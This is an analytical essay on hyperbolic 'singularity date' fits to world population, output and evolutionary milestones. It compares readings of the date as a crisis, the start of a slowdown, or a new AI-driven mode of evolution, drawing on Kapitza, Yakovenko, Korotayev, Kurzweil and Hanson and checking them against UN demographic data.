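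We have only one world population history to study, and it isn't finished, so we can't estimate how often such an acceleration ends in a crisis, how far off the predicted date usually is, or how many false alarms to expect. Population records from more than a few centuries ago are also scarce and uncertain, and no one knows which mechanism would cause a crisis or change of regime.

### Whether shared mathematics is enough

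Defenders of the crisis reading can reply that they don't need many cases, because systems with very different parts can follow the same mathematics. Physicists rely on this near phase transitions, where magnets and liquids share the same exponents even though their atoms behave differently. If coupled growth under strain always ends in a break, one case of such growth would justify a warning.

Johansen and Sornette provide a growth model that supports part of this argument. Let A be technology and K capital, with a fixed population:

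dA/dt = bA^θ K^β

dK/dt = aA^(1−α) K^α

Here a and b are constants, and α is between 0 and 1. With K held constant, technology reaches infinity in a finite time only if θ is above 1. When both can grow, θ + β only has to exceed 1. For example, if θ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, neither quantity would explode alone, but together they do, because more technology produces more capital, which funds more research. They must also diverge at the same date, since neither can become infinite without the other. This would explain why population, output and share prices might share a singularity date.

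The model explains how a common date could arise without coincidence. It doesn't support predicting a crisis at that date, because its solutions grow until they become infinite and it includes no damage, pollution or resource that runs out.

The velocity of a failing slope and the size of a population can follow the same hyperbola, but they accelerate for different reasons. Gravity keeps pulling on the slope while cracks reduce the rock that holds it up. The rising velocity is a symptom of that damage, so we have a reason to expect a collapse when the velocity diverges. In Kremer's account, population accelerates because more people have more ideas, and nothing necessarily weakens as a result.

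Supporters of the crisis reading would therefore have to identify and measure what corresponds to the load in world history. Carbon dioxide is a much better candidate than population, which makes Hüsler and Sornette's later argument more promising than the original one. But working out how much damage a given concentration does, and when, takes climate science, and the singularity date of a population curve doesn't help. Roodman suggests that an explosion could turn into an implosion if growth uses up natural resources, but the timing would likewise depend on the resources rather than the singularity date.

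The slowdown in population growth after about 1970 is the one clear change of regime in the record. It came some 80 years before Johansen and Sornette's date, and world population did not collapse.

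## Judging the date as the start of a slowdown

Von Foerster's singularity date, 13 November 2026, has passed. The United Nations estimated world population at about 8.3 billion in July, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The 1960 formula reaches that number in 2004 and gives more than 25 billion for 2020. Population is still growing, but at a falling rate, instead of exploding or collapsing, so the slowdown reading looks like the best match for the one famous date we can check. It is less obvious that we can use the date to tell when the slowdown happens.

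The 2024 revision of the UN's *World Population Prospects* projects that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026) gives the year as 2084. The 2024 revision still seems to be the newest, since the UN Population Division lists no new one among its launches for 2026, and bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026) still gave the same peak in November. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from 30 percent a decade earlier.

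Others expect the peak sooner. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick found fertility falling in 219 of 236 countries and territories, with no sign of it stabilising in any. They think world fertility probably fell below replacement level in 2026 and that population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*. The US Census Bureau expects about 10.2 billion people in 2060 (RZN.info's *Axios* (2026)).

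### When population fell behind the curve

Published dates for the departure from the curve range from the 1960s to 2000. The historian Alan MacEachern dates it to around 1993, while Birchenall thinks the formula worked until around the 1980s, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). Korotayev gives 1973, and Yakovenko puts it after 2000. These authors mostly agree about the population figures but compare different things with the curve.

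On the 1960 curve, the percentage growth rate is roughly 1 divided by the years left until the singularity, so it should have risen from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 2.1 percent in 1980. Kremer's figures for those years are 2.0 and 1.8 percent, so growth dropped below the curve's rate somewhere between them. But earlier growth had been faster than the curve's, so population was still about 12 percent above the curve in 1980 and only fell back to it in the mid-1990s. The slowdown therefore dates to the 1970s by growth rate and to the 1990s by total population.

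Yakovenko's later date for the slowdown is related to his plot of 1/N, where N is the population in billions. His hyperbola gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, but the actual population was about 6.1 billion. On the plot, this large error is only the difference between 0.12 and 0.16, on a scale that starts at about 1.7 in 1700. The plot is good for finding a singularity date, but it makes recent departures from the hyperbola look small.

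A more sensitive test uses the reciprocal of the growth rate, which on a simple hyperbola is the number of years left until the singularity. Kremer's figures give 120 years in 1900 and 50 in 1960. The reciprocal fell to a minimum of about 43 years in 1963, when growth peaked at 2.3 percent. By 2020 growth had fallen below 1 percent, so the reciprocal was more than 100 years, about what it was in 1900.

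*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) reports this kind of test on 206 population estimates. It finds that the hyperbola, with a singularity in 2026, describes about 290 years of growth very well, but that growth has followed a different pattern for the past six decades. It also says the hyperbola's divergence from the real figures became evident only in the late 1970s. Both can be true because a change in growth takes years to show up in the total.

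### How a cut-off turns a singularity into a turning point

The simplest way to keep the denominator of a hyperbola from reaching zero is to replace (t* − t)² with

(t* − t)² + τ²

where τ is a cut-off time. When the time left is ten times τ, this changes the expression by only 1 percent. At t* itself only τ² remains, so the denominator is at its smallest but isn't zero. It then grows again. Any quantity with this denominator follows the hyperbola for a long time, peaks at t* and declines.

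The result depends on which quantity we apply this to. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza applied it to the yearly increase in population. On a hyperbola the yearly increase is C/(t* − t)², so his equation is

dN/dt = C/((t* − t)² + τ²)

The total population is then

N = (C/τ) arccot((t* − t)/τ)

The arccotangent rises from 0 in the distant past to π in the distant future, so population follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at πC/τ, with its inflection point at t*. Unlike a logistic curve, Kapitza's curve starts as a hyperbola rather than an exponential.

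In 1996 Kapitza set t* at 2007, C at about 186 billion person-years and τ at 42 years. With these values, the yearly increase should have peaked at about 105 million in 2007, and population should eventually approach 14 billion. He later moved t* to 2000, but Yakovenko points out that the yearly increase had already peaked by then.

Yakovenko applies the cut-off to the population itself:

N = C/√((t* − t)² + τ²)

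This gives a peak of C/τ at t*, followed by a decline that mirrors the rise. The next table compares the three formulas, all with Yakovenko's values of C = 263 billion person-years and τ = 32 years.

| Time | Hyperbola (billions) | Kapitza's formula (billions) | Yakovenko's formula (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 years before t* | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 64 years before | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
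| 32 years before | 8.2 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| 16 years before | 16.4 | 9.1 | 7.4 |
| At t* | infinite | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| 32 years after | undefined | 19.4 | 5.8 |

At 128 years before the singularity date, the formulas differ by about 3 percent, which is less than the uncertainty in most historical population estimates. After that, one leads to an infinite population, another to a plateau and the third to a decline. An analyst with data only up to that point could not tell which outcome to expect.

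### Yakovenko's peak in 2030

Yakovenko fitted his formula to population since 1700, with a small correction for the earliest part of the period. He got t* = 2030, τ = 32 years and a maximum of 8.23 billion people. The fit is very close in recent years. For 2023 it gives 8.04 billion, compared with the World Bank's 8.062 billion, the latest figure he used.

World population has nevertheless passed the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion, or soon will. To stay below it until 2030, population could grow by only 168 million in the seven years after 2023, or 24 million a year. It is growing by roughly 70 million a year, so the World Bank series should have passed the maximum around the end of 2025. The UN's figure of 8.3 billion is also above it, though Yakovenko warns that his fit may not apply to UN figures, which are slightly higher than the World Bank's.

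The date looks no better. Yakovenko's formula requires growth of about 0.4 percent in 2026, roughly half the actual rate, and zero in 2030. The UN's main projection puts the population peak more than fifty years later. Yakovenko replies that his date is roughly compatible with the low scenarios, that the UN has been lowering its forecasts, and that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. The last point is fair if the aim is to describe twelve thousand years of growth, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether 2030 is special.

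The year 2030 also depends on the assumed shape of the slowdown. Yakovenko notes that dates of 2040 and 2050 fit the data up to 2000 decently, but that with those dates his square-root formula can't match the later data for any value of τ. This rules out those dates only if his formula is right. Someone who expected a more gradual slowdown could still use a later t*.

#### The human lifespan as a cut-off

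Yakovenko's reason for expecting a cut-off resembles the argument from generation time. He uses the growth time, the reciprocal of the growth rate, which on the hyperbola shrinks to zero at t*. He compares this shrinking to turbulence, where the same pattern repeats at ever smaller scales until viscosity stops it. For population, he thinks the smallest scale is one person's lifespan. In his formula the growth time has a minimum of 2τ, or 64 years, which is comparable to a human life.

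This match is fairly easy to get. The cut-off enters the formula as 32 years, which is close to a human generation, and twice that is close to a lifespan. A match to either would have seemed meaningful. Average life expectancy also more than doubled over the three centuries he fitted, so lifespan isn't a fixed scale.

The argument also doesn't support his claim that population may decline soon simply because its growth can't accelerate any further. A lifespan can explain why acceleration stops, but not why growth should then fall to zero and turn negative. If the growth time can't fall below 64 years, population could keep growing at about 1.6 percent a year indefinitely, like Solomonoff's computers after they reached their one-month floor.

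Yakovenko has a second derivation that does produce a decline. He gives population a partner variable, an angle φ, and writes

dN/dt = N² cos φ/C

dφ/dt = N sin φ/C

While φ is close to zero, cos φ is close to 1 and the first equation is the ordinary hyperbolic law. The angle φ grows with the population, and at t* it reaches 90 degrees, where cos φ is zero and growth stops. After t*, cos φ is negative, and the interaction between people that used to increase the population now reduces it.

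It is hard to say what φ measures. Yakovenko suggests it is the excess carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but he calls the match approximate because the fitted width is 32 years for population and 40 years for carbon dioxide. He doesn't explain how more carbon dioxide would turn population growth negative at exactly this level. In a more general version of the equations, population eventually settles at 443 million, about what it was before 1700, but nothing in the demographic record suggests that it will.

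He uses Kapitza's formula for the carbon dioxide level itself. The gas stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so its level can't peak soon, but its yearly increase can. He takes t* = 2030 from the population fit and expects that increase to peak at 2.9 parts per million. The same cut-off thus gives a peak in one quantity and an inflection point in another, and he chose between them based on the data and the physics, not the singularity.

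#### What actually slowed population growth

Demographers usually explain the slowdown through births and deaths. Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies allowed more children to survive, so population grew quickly even though people weren't having more children. Families then had fewer children, helped by contraception and the move to cities (Newsbomb, *Ο κόσμος θα τελειώσει σε δύο εβδομάδες, Παρασκευή και 13*, 2026). The average number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now. The birth rate is slightly less than half its 1960 level, close to the cut that von Foerster's group had proposed.

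None of this depended on how close the hyperbola was to t*. Probably no one could have predicted from the population curve when fertility would fall.

### Three slowdowns with different dates

People who say that population growth "peaked" can mean that the percentage growth rate, the number of people added each year, or the population itself reached its maximum. These peaks come in that order, often decades apart.

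The yearly increase is the growth rate times the population, so it can keep rising while the growth rate falls. In Kremer's figures, the growth rate fell from 2.0 to 1.8 percent between 1960 and 1980, but the yearly increase rose from about 60 million to about 80 million because there were many more people. The yearly increase peaked around 1990, at roughly 93 million in UN estimates.

The population peak comes later still. Even if women have only enough children to replace themselves, population keeps growing while large earlier generations reach childbearing age. Demographers call this momentum. RZN.info reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to keep population rising for about 30 years after fertility drops below replacement.

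The table below shows when each slowdown happened or is expected. The last two columns give the dates that follow from Kapitza's 1996 constants and from Yakovenko's fit.

| Slowdown | Record or projection | Kapitza's formula | Yakovenko's formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest percentage growth | 1963, about 2.3 percent | 1989, 1.7 percent | 1998, 1.6 percent |
| Largest yearly increase | around 1990, about 93 million | 2007, about 105 million | 2007, about 99 million |
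| Largest population | mid-2080s, 10.3 billion (UN) | never; approaches 14 billion | 2030, 8.2 billion |

(Some sources put the highest percentage growth around 1970, at 2.1 percent. They probably use averages over several years, which smooth out the sharp maximum of 1963.)

Von Foerster's date falls somewhere in the middle of a slowdown that will last about a century. The population growth rate peaked 63 years before the date, and the largest yearly increase came about 37 years before it. The population should peak nearly 60 years after the date on the UN's projection, or 30 years after it if Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right.

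Both formulas put the three events in the right order but space them wrongly. Yakovenko's fits them into 32 years, whereas the real events will span 90 to 120 years. The slowdown began earlier than either formula allows and is more gradual. This is easy to miss from the totals alone, because the formulas give 8.2 billion and 8.8 billion for 2026, on either side of the real figure. But for 2062 they give 5.8 billion and 11 billion.

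If Kapitza and Yakovenko had known in advance that the cut-off τ was 30 or 40 years, they could have correctly predicted that the hyperbola would fail within a few decades of t*, but not which of the three slowdowns would occur at t*. Each chose a slowdown by deciding where to put τ² in the formula, and in both cases that slowdown happened at a time other than t* or seems likely to.

### Korotayev's case for an inflection point

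Korotayev extends the slowdown interpretation from population to the whole milestone series. He thinks the singularity date indicates an inflection point, after which the pace of global evolution will slow in the long term. He rejects the idea that technology will speed up by orders of magnitude around 2029.

He argues mainly from world population, which followed the same law as the milestone rate and had almost the same singularity date. Population stopped following that law in the early 1970s, several decades before t*. He concludes that the milestone rate has also begun to slow, again some decades before t*. He adds that world output also started to slow around 1973.

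The population curve reached its inflection point, where the yearly increase stops rising, around 1990. He uses the term for 1973, which is roughly when the growth rate stopped keeping up with the hyperbola. For milestones, the diverging quantity is already a rate, the number of milestones per year, so an inflection point in total development is a peak in that rate.

Korotayev calculated in 2018 that the milestone formula gives about one milestone per millennium around AD 29 and one per century around 1829. If the slowdown mirrored the acceleration, the pace would be back to one per century around 2229 and one per millennium around 4029. He doesn't make this prediction, but it shows how much more a full S-curve implies about the future than the statement that the pace has stopped rising.

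Two other authors had already proposed logistic versions. As Korotayev describes it, Modis thinks the growth of complexity was fastest around 2000 and that this was the inflection point of a logistic curve. David LePoire, who studies long-run trends in energy and complexity, divides history into the evolution of life, of humans and of technological civilisation. He suggests that three more phases should follow, because only half of the discoveries on a logistic curve have been made by the inflection point. The next phase would include advanced biotechnology and the integration of people with computers. LePoire expects change to continue but to stop accelerating. He attributes the end of the acceleration to higher energy costs, limited resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of looking after the environment.

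### How a logistic curve can pass for a hyperbola

A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start, while a hyperbola's rises. Population's growth rate rose for centuries before 1963, so an ordinary logistic curve can't describe the whole record, whatever population does from now on. An S-curve with a hyperbolic start, like Kapitza's, can come much closer.

The pace of milestones can also be plotted against milestone number instead of calendar year. On Korotayev's hyperbola, each gap is about half of the time remaining before the singularity, so the pace roughly doubles from one milestone to the next. The same series is therefore hyperbolic in calendar time and exponential in milestone number, and a logistic curve also looks exponential at the beginning.

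A logistic curve stays close to the exponential it started from for a long time. It is 10 percent below the exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and 50 percent below at the inflection point. But the gaps between milestones are so irregular that the singularity dates implied by single milestones differ by centuries, and an error of a factor of two is not unusual. A slowdown would therefore be undetectable until about the inflection point, and confirming it would take several more milestones.

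The close fit to a hyperbola isn't evidence for or against Modis and LePoire's view, because the early part of the curve gives almost no information about where the ceiling is or whether there is one.

### Evidence that the pace is slowing

The best test would be to count the milestones since the lists were compiled. The hyperbola predicted one in about 2012 and several more by now. Modis dates his next milestone, AI, to 2023. That is 28 years after his 1995 entry, which came about 45 years after the one before it. By this count the pace was still rising, but more slowly than the hyperbola predicted. A single gap is weak evidence, particularly when the person testing the theory also decides what counts as a milestone.

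A compiler's reluctance to call recent events historic can also leave long gaps at the end of a list that look like a slowdown. So even if recent gaps were clearly longer, they would be weak evidence of a slowdown unless lists compiled much later showed the same gaps.

Korotayev therefore relies on evidence from outside the lists. Population is the strongest evidence, and world output also supports him. He and his colleagues had fitted output with a curve that goes to infinity in 2005, and in 1976 the political scientist Rein Taagepera had found the same date. Output did not explode that year. Its measured growth slowed from nearly 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, by the usual historical estimates, to about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

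The studies of innovation that he cites are less convincing. One is a 2005 paper in which Jonathan Huebner used lists of events in the history of science and technology, along with American patents, to argue that the rate of innovation peaked more than a century ago. If that is right, it contradicts the milestone series, which accelerates throughout the twentieth century, so it can't support both the hyperbola up to 2000 and a slowdown near t*. The recall objection also applies to Huebner's lists, as it does to any list of events. Another is Robert Gordon's 2012 paper on whether American economic growth is over, but it covers productivity and living standards in one country, not the pace of major change worldwide.

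#### Objections to the inflection reading

A critic could accept all the evidence of slowing and still object that it supports only the weakest reading, that the hyperbolic law has stopped applying, which had to happen at some point before t*. To show an inflection point, Korotayev would need evidence that the pace of development keeps falling, not just that it has stopped accelerating.

Population growth has stalled before and later resumed, so judging the date as the start of a slowdown calls for caution. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues describe a period of more than 500 years around the time of the Roman Empire when world population stayed close to 200 million. An observer near the end of that period would have had good reason to think growth was over. It resumed after the western empire fell and eventually became far faster than before. The Black Death caused another temporary interruption.

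Korotayev could reply that the present slowdown differs from the earlier ones, when disease and disorder held population back and growth recovered once they eased. This time people are healthier and richer than ever and have chosen smaller families, in almost every country that demographers have studied. Only a large and widespread change in behaviour would bring back the growth rates of the 1960s. So for population, a lasting slowdown is by far the most likely outcome, even if t* doesn't give its date.

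The step from population to technology is weaker. In Kremer's model, slower population growth slows technology because people are the only source of ideas. Korotayev's inference is reasonable if that remains true. But if machines can also produce ideas, the number of people no longer limits the pace of discovery, and we can infer little about technology from the slowdown in population.

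## Judging the date as the start of a new mode of evolution

The boldest reading of a singularity date is that the old law ends near t* because something new, usually machine intelligence, takes over the process behind it. If machines came up with ideas instead of people, technology could go on accelerating while population levelled off. Those who read the date this way disagree about what comes next. Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread through the universe, Panov and his colleague Akop Nazaretyan think civilisation may not survive the change, and Leonid Grinin and his co-authors expect a technological revolution and then a slowdown.

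### Kurzweil's new carrier

Kurzweil (2005), in the *Epilogue* to *The Singularity Is Near*, argues that the human brain's ability to model the world, together with the thumb, started "another form of evolution: technology", which continued the acceleration that biology had begun. He expects machine intelligence to extend this acceleration. Once engineers understand how the brain works and can run its methods on much faster hardware, the resulting intelligence can improve its own design, and each improvement speeds up the next.

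He doesn't expect anything to become infinite. In a 2003 exchange with the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he argued for double-exponential growth, which has no singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used a different equation:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

If x starts at 1, it reaches infinity at time n. The singularity comes after one unit of time when n = 1 (an exponent of 2) and after 100 units when n = 100 (an exponent of 1.01). As n grows, the solution approaches an ordinary exponential. A difference in the exponent that is too small to measure can therefore determine whether the equation has a singularity.

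Kurzweil also assumes a ceiling on computation. He estimates that the universe can support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, and that our civilisation will reach 10⁶⁰ by 2099. These numbers are very speculative, but any acceleration that ends at a ceiling must have an inflection point. He and Korotayev therefore disagree less about the shape of the curve than about how much of it lies ahead.

"Singularity" here means something like a black hole's event horizon, which we can't see past because we can't imagine what a much more powerful intelligence would think or do. But the infinity at an event horizon is only a coordinate singularity. The comparison describes a limit on our foresight and gives no reason to expect a particular event at t*. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, comes from projections of computing power, not from a hyperbola fitted to history.

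### Survival or collapse

Panov (2015), in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, treats each milestone as the solution to a crisis. The milestones, and therefore the crises, get closer together towards t*, so he calls the singularity "a crisis of crises". He dates it to 2004 ± 15 years, but also describes it as a period covering roughly the first half of this century. He considers the infinity at t* a mathematical artefact and concludes only that a different law must replace the one that four billion years of acceleration have followed.

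His claims about the time after t* come from a separate argument about extraterrestrial civilisations. A civilisation like ours has been sending signals into space for only a few decades, so any civilisation we detect has probably survived its own singularity. It must have found ways to deter aggression, limit consumption, overcome the self-interest of states and companies, and protect its environment, because civilisations that fail to do so decline or perish.

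This argument is conditional because it describes survivors without showing that any exist. Panov says it is unknown whether humanity is changing fast enough to survive, and he warns against extrapolating from before the singularity to after it.

Panov also expects science to lose its leading role, because the number of scientists and publications can't keep doubling every 10 to 15 years. Harper reports that in a later chapter Panov suggests combining science with disembodied AI as the new means of discovery. He proposes this as a way past the limit on science's growth, but his milestone formula doesn't predict a role for AI.

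In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) calls the coming transition a "polyfurcation", a point from which history could branch in several directions, and expects it around the middle of the century. His central claim is that a society's internal stability depends on the quality of its cultural restraints divided by the power of its technology. If weapons improve and restraints don't, the society becomes more likely to destroy itself. Technology also protects it from outside shocks such as climate changes, so a powerful society has more to fear from its own decisions than a primitive one does.

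As evidence, he cites calculations in which killings per head fell unevenly over thousands of years while weapons became far deadlier. This supports the idea that restraint has grown along with technology. But he gives no independent measure of restraint, and if we judge it by whether a society survived, no collapse could contradict his law. The fall in killings also offers limited reassurance about the future, because a single war with modern weapons could reverse it.

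Nazaretyan relies too heavily on the milestone series when he dismisses outside causes of extinction, such as meteorites, because the great transitions followed one another as if on a schedule. Geologists have physical evidence of a large impact at the time the dinosaurs died out. An extinction's place in a sequence of milestones is much weaker evidence of its cause, especially if the way people recall the past helped produce the sequence.

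In *Our last century*, Nazaretyan, Ismailov and Sazhienko add that the actions of present generations will determine how the turning point happens and where evolution goes next. If so, we can't predict from the date which branch evolution will take.

### A revolution followed by slower change

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, divide the history of technology into four "production principles": hunting and gathering, crafts and farming, trade and industry, and a scientific-cybernetic principle that began around 1950. Each principle goes through a cycle of six phases, from the first appearance of new methods in a few places to the preparation of the next principle. The relative lengths of the phases stay roughly the same from one principle to the next, so Grinin and his coauthors use the completed cycles to forecast the current one.

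In one analysis, the rate of phase changes over the past 40,000 years follows a hyperbola with a singularity in the early twenty-second century. This is about eighty years later than the dates Korotayev obtained from the Modis and Panov lists with the same kind of formula. The series runs into the first decades of the twenty-second century, so some of its phases are forecasts. Cycles that keep the same proportions and shrink by a similar factor each time will look roughly hyperbolic anyway, so at least part of the close fit probably comes from the theory used to construct the series.

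Their forecast for machines is more specific than Panov's. They expect the current revolution to last until the 2060s or 2070s and to end with the wide use of self-regulating systems that work without human intervention. In their forecast, technology speeds up strongly after the 2030s, then slows in the late twenty-first and early twenty-second centuries. They think the ageing of the world's population will be a major cause of both the speed-up and the slowdown. Harper reports that they expect a more managed society afterwards, one that no longer consumes for the sake of consuming.

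Both Kurzweil and Grinin's group expect intelligent machines, but they predict opposite futures with them. The hyperbola can't be used to choose between these predictions because it is undefined after t*.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson has a version of the new-mode idea that doesn't need a singularity. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, separated by transitions to much faster growth.

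If x is the output of an old mode and y that of a new one, he combines them as

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When the parameter a is 1, the two modes add up. A larger a makes the switch between them more sudden, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The fitted value is 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming, which competed with each other for land and labour. It is 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry, where industry both helped farming and drew on it.

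| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Number of doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold | more than 9.2 |

(The speed-ups follow from his doubling times. The first row counts doublings of brain size, and the others count doublings of output.)

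Hanson projects the next mode by assuming that it will speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes did. If the current doubling time of 6.3 years fell by the earlier factors of 246, 152 or 144, the world economy would double every 9, 15 or 16 days, respectively. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision disappears if we use his other model, which is a sum of four exponentials. It has the same number of adjustable parameters and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. Its industrial doubling time is 15 years. It also has an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he finds hard to interpret. The speed-ups between modes range from about 4-fold to 270-fold, so the next doubling time could be anything from three weeks to four years.

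Hanson's other estimates vary too. In June 1998, his *Long-Run Growth Trends* projected a doubling time of between one month and four years, starting within about 50 years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), from the same month, used a model of investment and put the switch to fast growth roughly a century and a half away. Ten years later, he wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that a 60- to 250-fold speed-up would shorten a 15-year doubling time to between a week and a month, but those figures give three weeks to three months. A range of a week to a month would be about right for an initial doubling time of six years.

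#### How much the inference rests on

World output has gone through only two such transitions, to farming and to industry. Hanson gets a third speed-up by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, though he admits it isn't directly comparable. Even if all three speed-ups were independent draws from one fixed distribution, the next draw would have a 50 percent chance of falling outside their range, because each of the four draws has a one-in-four chance of being the largest and the same chance of being the smallest.

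The early data are also thin. For the hunting era before 10,000 BC, Hanson used two population estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. The data don't contradict a steady doubling time for that era, but it is still an assumption. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he concedes that the data on animals, foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor". A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *does economic history point toward a singularity* notes that Hanson's paper, like most work on the subject, doesn't systematically address how to measure the quality of a fit.

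Growth since 2000 is a further test of the model with gradual transitions. In that model, the transition to industry is not yet complete, and growth should still be rising towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. The fitted values imply growth of about 5 percent a year in 2000 and 5.5 percent in 2020, so output should have increased about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but by the usual figures it doubled. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two series value new goods. But growth was also slower than in the 1950s and 1960s, and under the model it should have been faster. The 6.3-year doubling time, on which the two-week forecast depends, is therefore doubtful.

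The estimate of the timing is even weaker. The next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996 if industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, or should begin in 2072 if it lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did. Hanson found that fitting the model only to data up to 1900 moved the industrial transition from 2020 to 2060 but hardly changed the doubling time, and concluded that timing estimates are less reliable than growth rates. The abstract of the final version, Hanson (2000), says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

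#### Why the steps resemble a hyperbola

In Hanson's history, output grows a few hundredfold during each mode, and the next mode grows a few hundred times faster, or slightly less. His steps therefore roughly follow a hyperbola, with flat stretches in between. His best-fitting hyperbola went to infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent. It fit much worse than his own models, though they have more adjustable parameters.

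If the steps continued forever, they would also produce a singularity. A mode that doubles every two weeks would complete nine doublings in 18 weeks. If each later mode were 150 times faster than the one before and also lasted nine doublings, all the later modes together would take less than a day. This satisfies both of Ord's conditions, since growth would be infinite over a finite time. Hanson avoids the infinity by assuming that the sequence stops, and he expects growth to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

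Hanson's account has a practical advantage over a singularity date because it describes what the start of a new mode would look like. *Robin Hanson* (Finney, 2004) reposts an essay in which Hanson imagines a transition as gradual as the one to industry. World growth is 6 percent in 2040, 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044 and 500 percent in 2046. The years are only an example, but anyone watching the growth rate would notice the change without knowing t*.

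Under Hanson's model, one could also look for the new mode inside the old economy before it affects total growth. For instance, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. For the next mode, he points to computer hardware, which had long doubled every one to two years. That is extremely fast for an economy, but 20 to 50 times slower than the growth in his preferred forecast.

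### What makes machine intelligence a candidate

These fits use only data on population, output and past events, so they contain no information about intelligent machines. Someone who believes the old pattern is ending still needs separate evidence that something will replace it, that the replacement will be machine intelligence, and that it will be faster.

Hanson gives a separate economic argument. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so cheaper energy or better factories can speed up total growth only slightly. People have so far been essential to production, and it takes about two decades to raise and educate a worker. Machines that could do almost everything people do would remove this limit, since factories could produce them as fast as demand grew and copying a trained one would cost very little. He thought scanning and simulating human brains was the most likely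 route, but the argument doesn't depend on how the machines are made.

Finney asked how this fits with an earlier paper in which Hanson concluded that the world economy is slow to absorb even very widely useful technologies, such as computers. Hanson could reply that computers mostly helped workers, while human-level machines would replace them. Even so, the argument for machines doesn't imply a doubling time of two weeks in particular. A reader of Overcoming Bias quotes another of Hanson's papers, in which machine intelligence makes the world economy double every 18 months. According to the 2004 essay, simple growth models can also allow doubling times of a month, a week or less.

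### The theory of major evolutionary transitions

To judge whether AI would be a new mode of evolution and not just a very useful technology, we need a standard that doesn't depend on AI. Biologists have one. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, 1995) discusses about eight major changes in the history of life, including the linking of genes into chromosomes, the origin of cells with a nucleus, multicellular bodies, insect colonies and human language.

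Many of the transitions they cite changed how living things store and pass on information. In many of them, units that used to reproduce independently also became parts of a larger whole and could no longer reproduce without it. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but now multiply only inside cells.

AI meets the information criterion fairly well. A trained system is a file, and copying the file copies its skills exactly, whereas each person has to learn a language or a trade from the beginning. Computers have copied text and programs for decades, so only the copying of general skills is new. But people still choose which systems to train, copy and delete, so the selection is more like crop breeding than natural selection.

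The reproduction criterion is much harder to meet. AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, but people can have children without AI. The two have not become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Korotayev and LePoire argue in *The Singularity in Big History* that complex systems never arise from scratch, and that each new level combines structures from the level before. If that holds here, we should expect people and machines to combine closely before a machine civilisation develops on its own.

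Under the theory, a transition need not speed anything up. For example, cells with a nucleus appeared very roughly two billion years ago, but large animals appeared only about 600 million years ago. We therefore need two further criteria to read the date as the start of a new mode of evolution: a shorter generation time and growth that no longer depends on human numbers.

An AI system can go through a round of improvement in months, compared with almost thirty years for a human generation. This could support much faster growth than population ever had, though the growth would still be finite. For growth to be independent of human numbers, machines would have to do nearly all the research, manufacturing and maintenance that produces more machines. They don't do this yet, and how close they are has to be measured, starting with how much of AI research is automated.

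### Whether earlier milestones were changes of carrier

Kurzweil gives a good reason to doubt that the acceleration must end with human beings. The milestone series has already passed from genes to brains, and then to language, writing, printing and computers. Each of these carriers of information overcame limits of the one before. Someone who knew only genetic evolution could have argued that no species can change much in less than thousands of years, but people changed faster once they could teach one another. A limit on human population or human thought may likewise apply to only one stage.

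This answers the objection from generation time only if that objection is about human generations rather than the infinity itself. It also makes a further change of carrier more believable, since several have happened before. But we would see an unbroken series of successful changes however unlikely they were, because nobody would exist to record them on a planet where one had failed.

The growth record doesn't match the changes of information carrier very well. Hanson points out that language, writing and the printing press didn't start new growth modes in his data, whereas farming did, even though it isn't a new way of storing information. A new carrier is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large jump in growth. Even if AI turned out to be the next carrier, we would still need the economic argument to show that growth would speed up.

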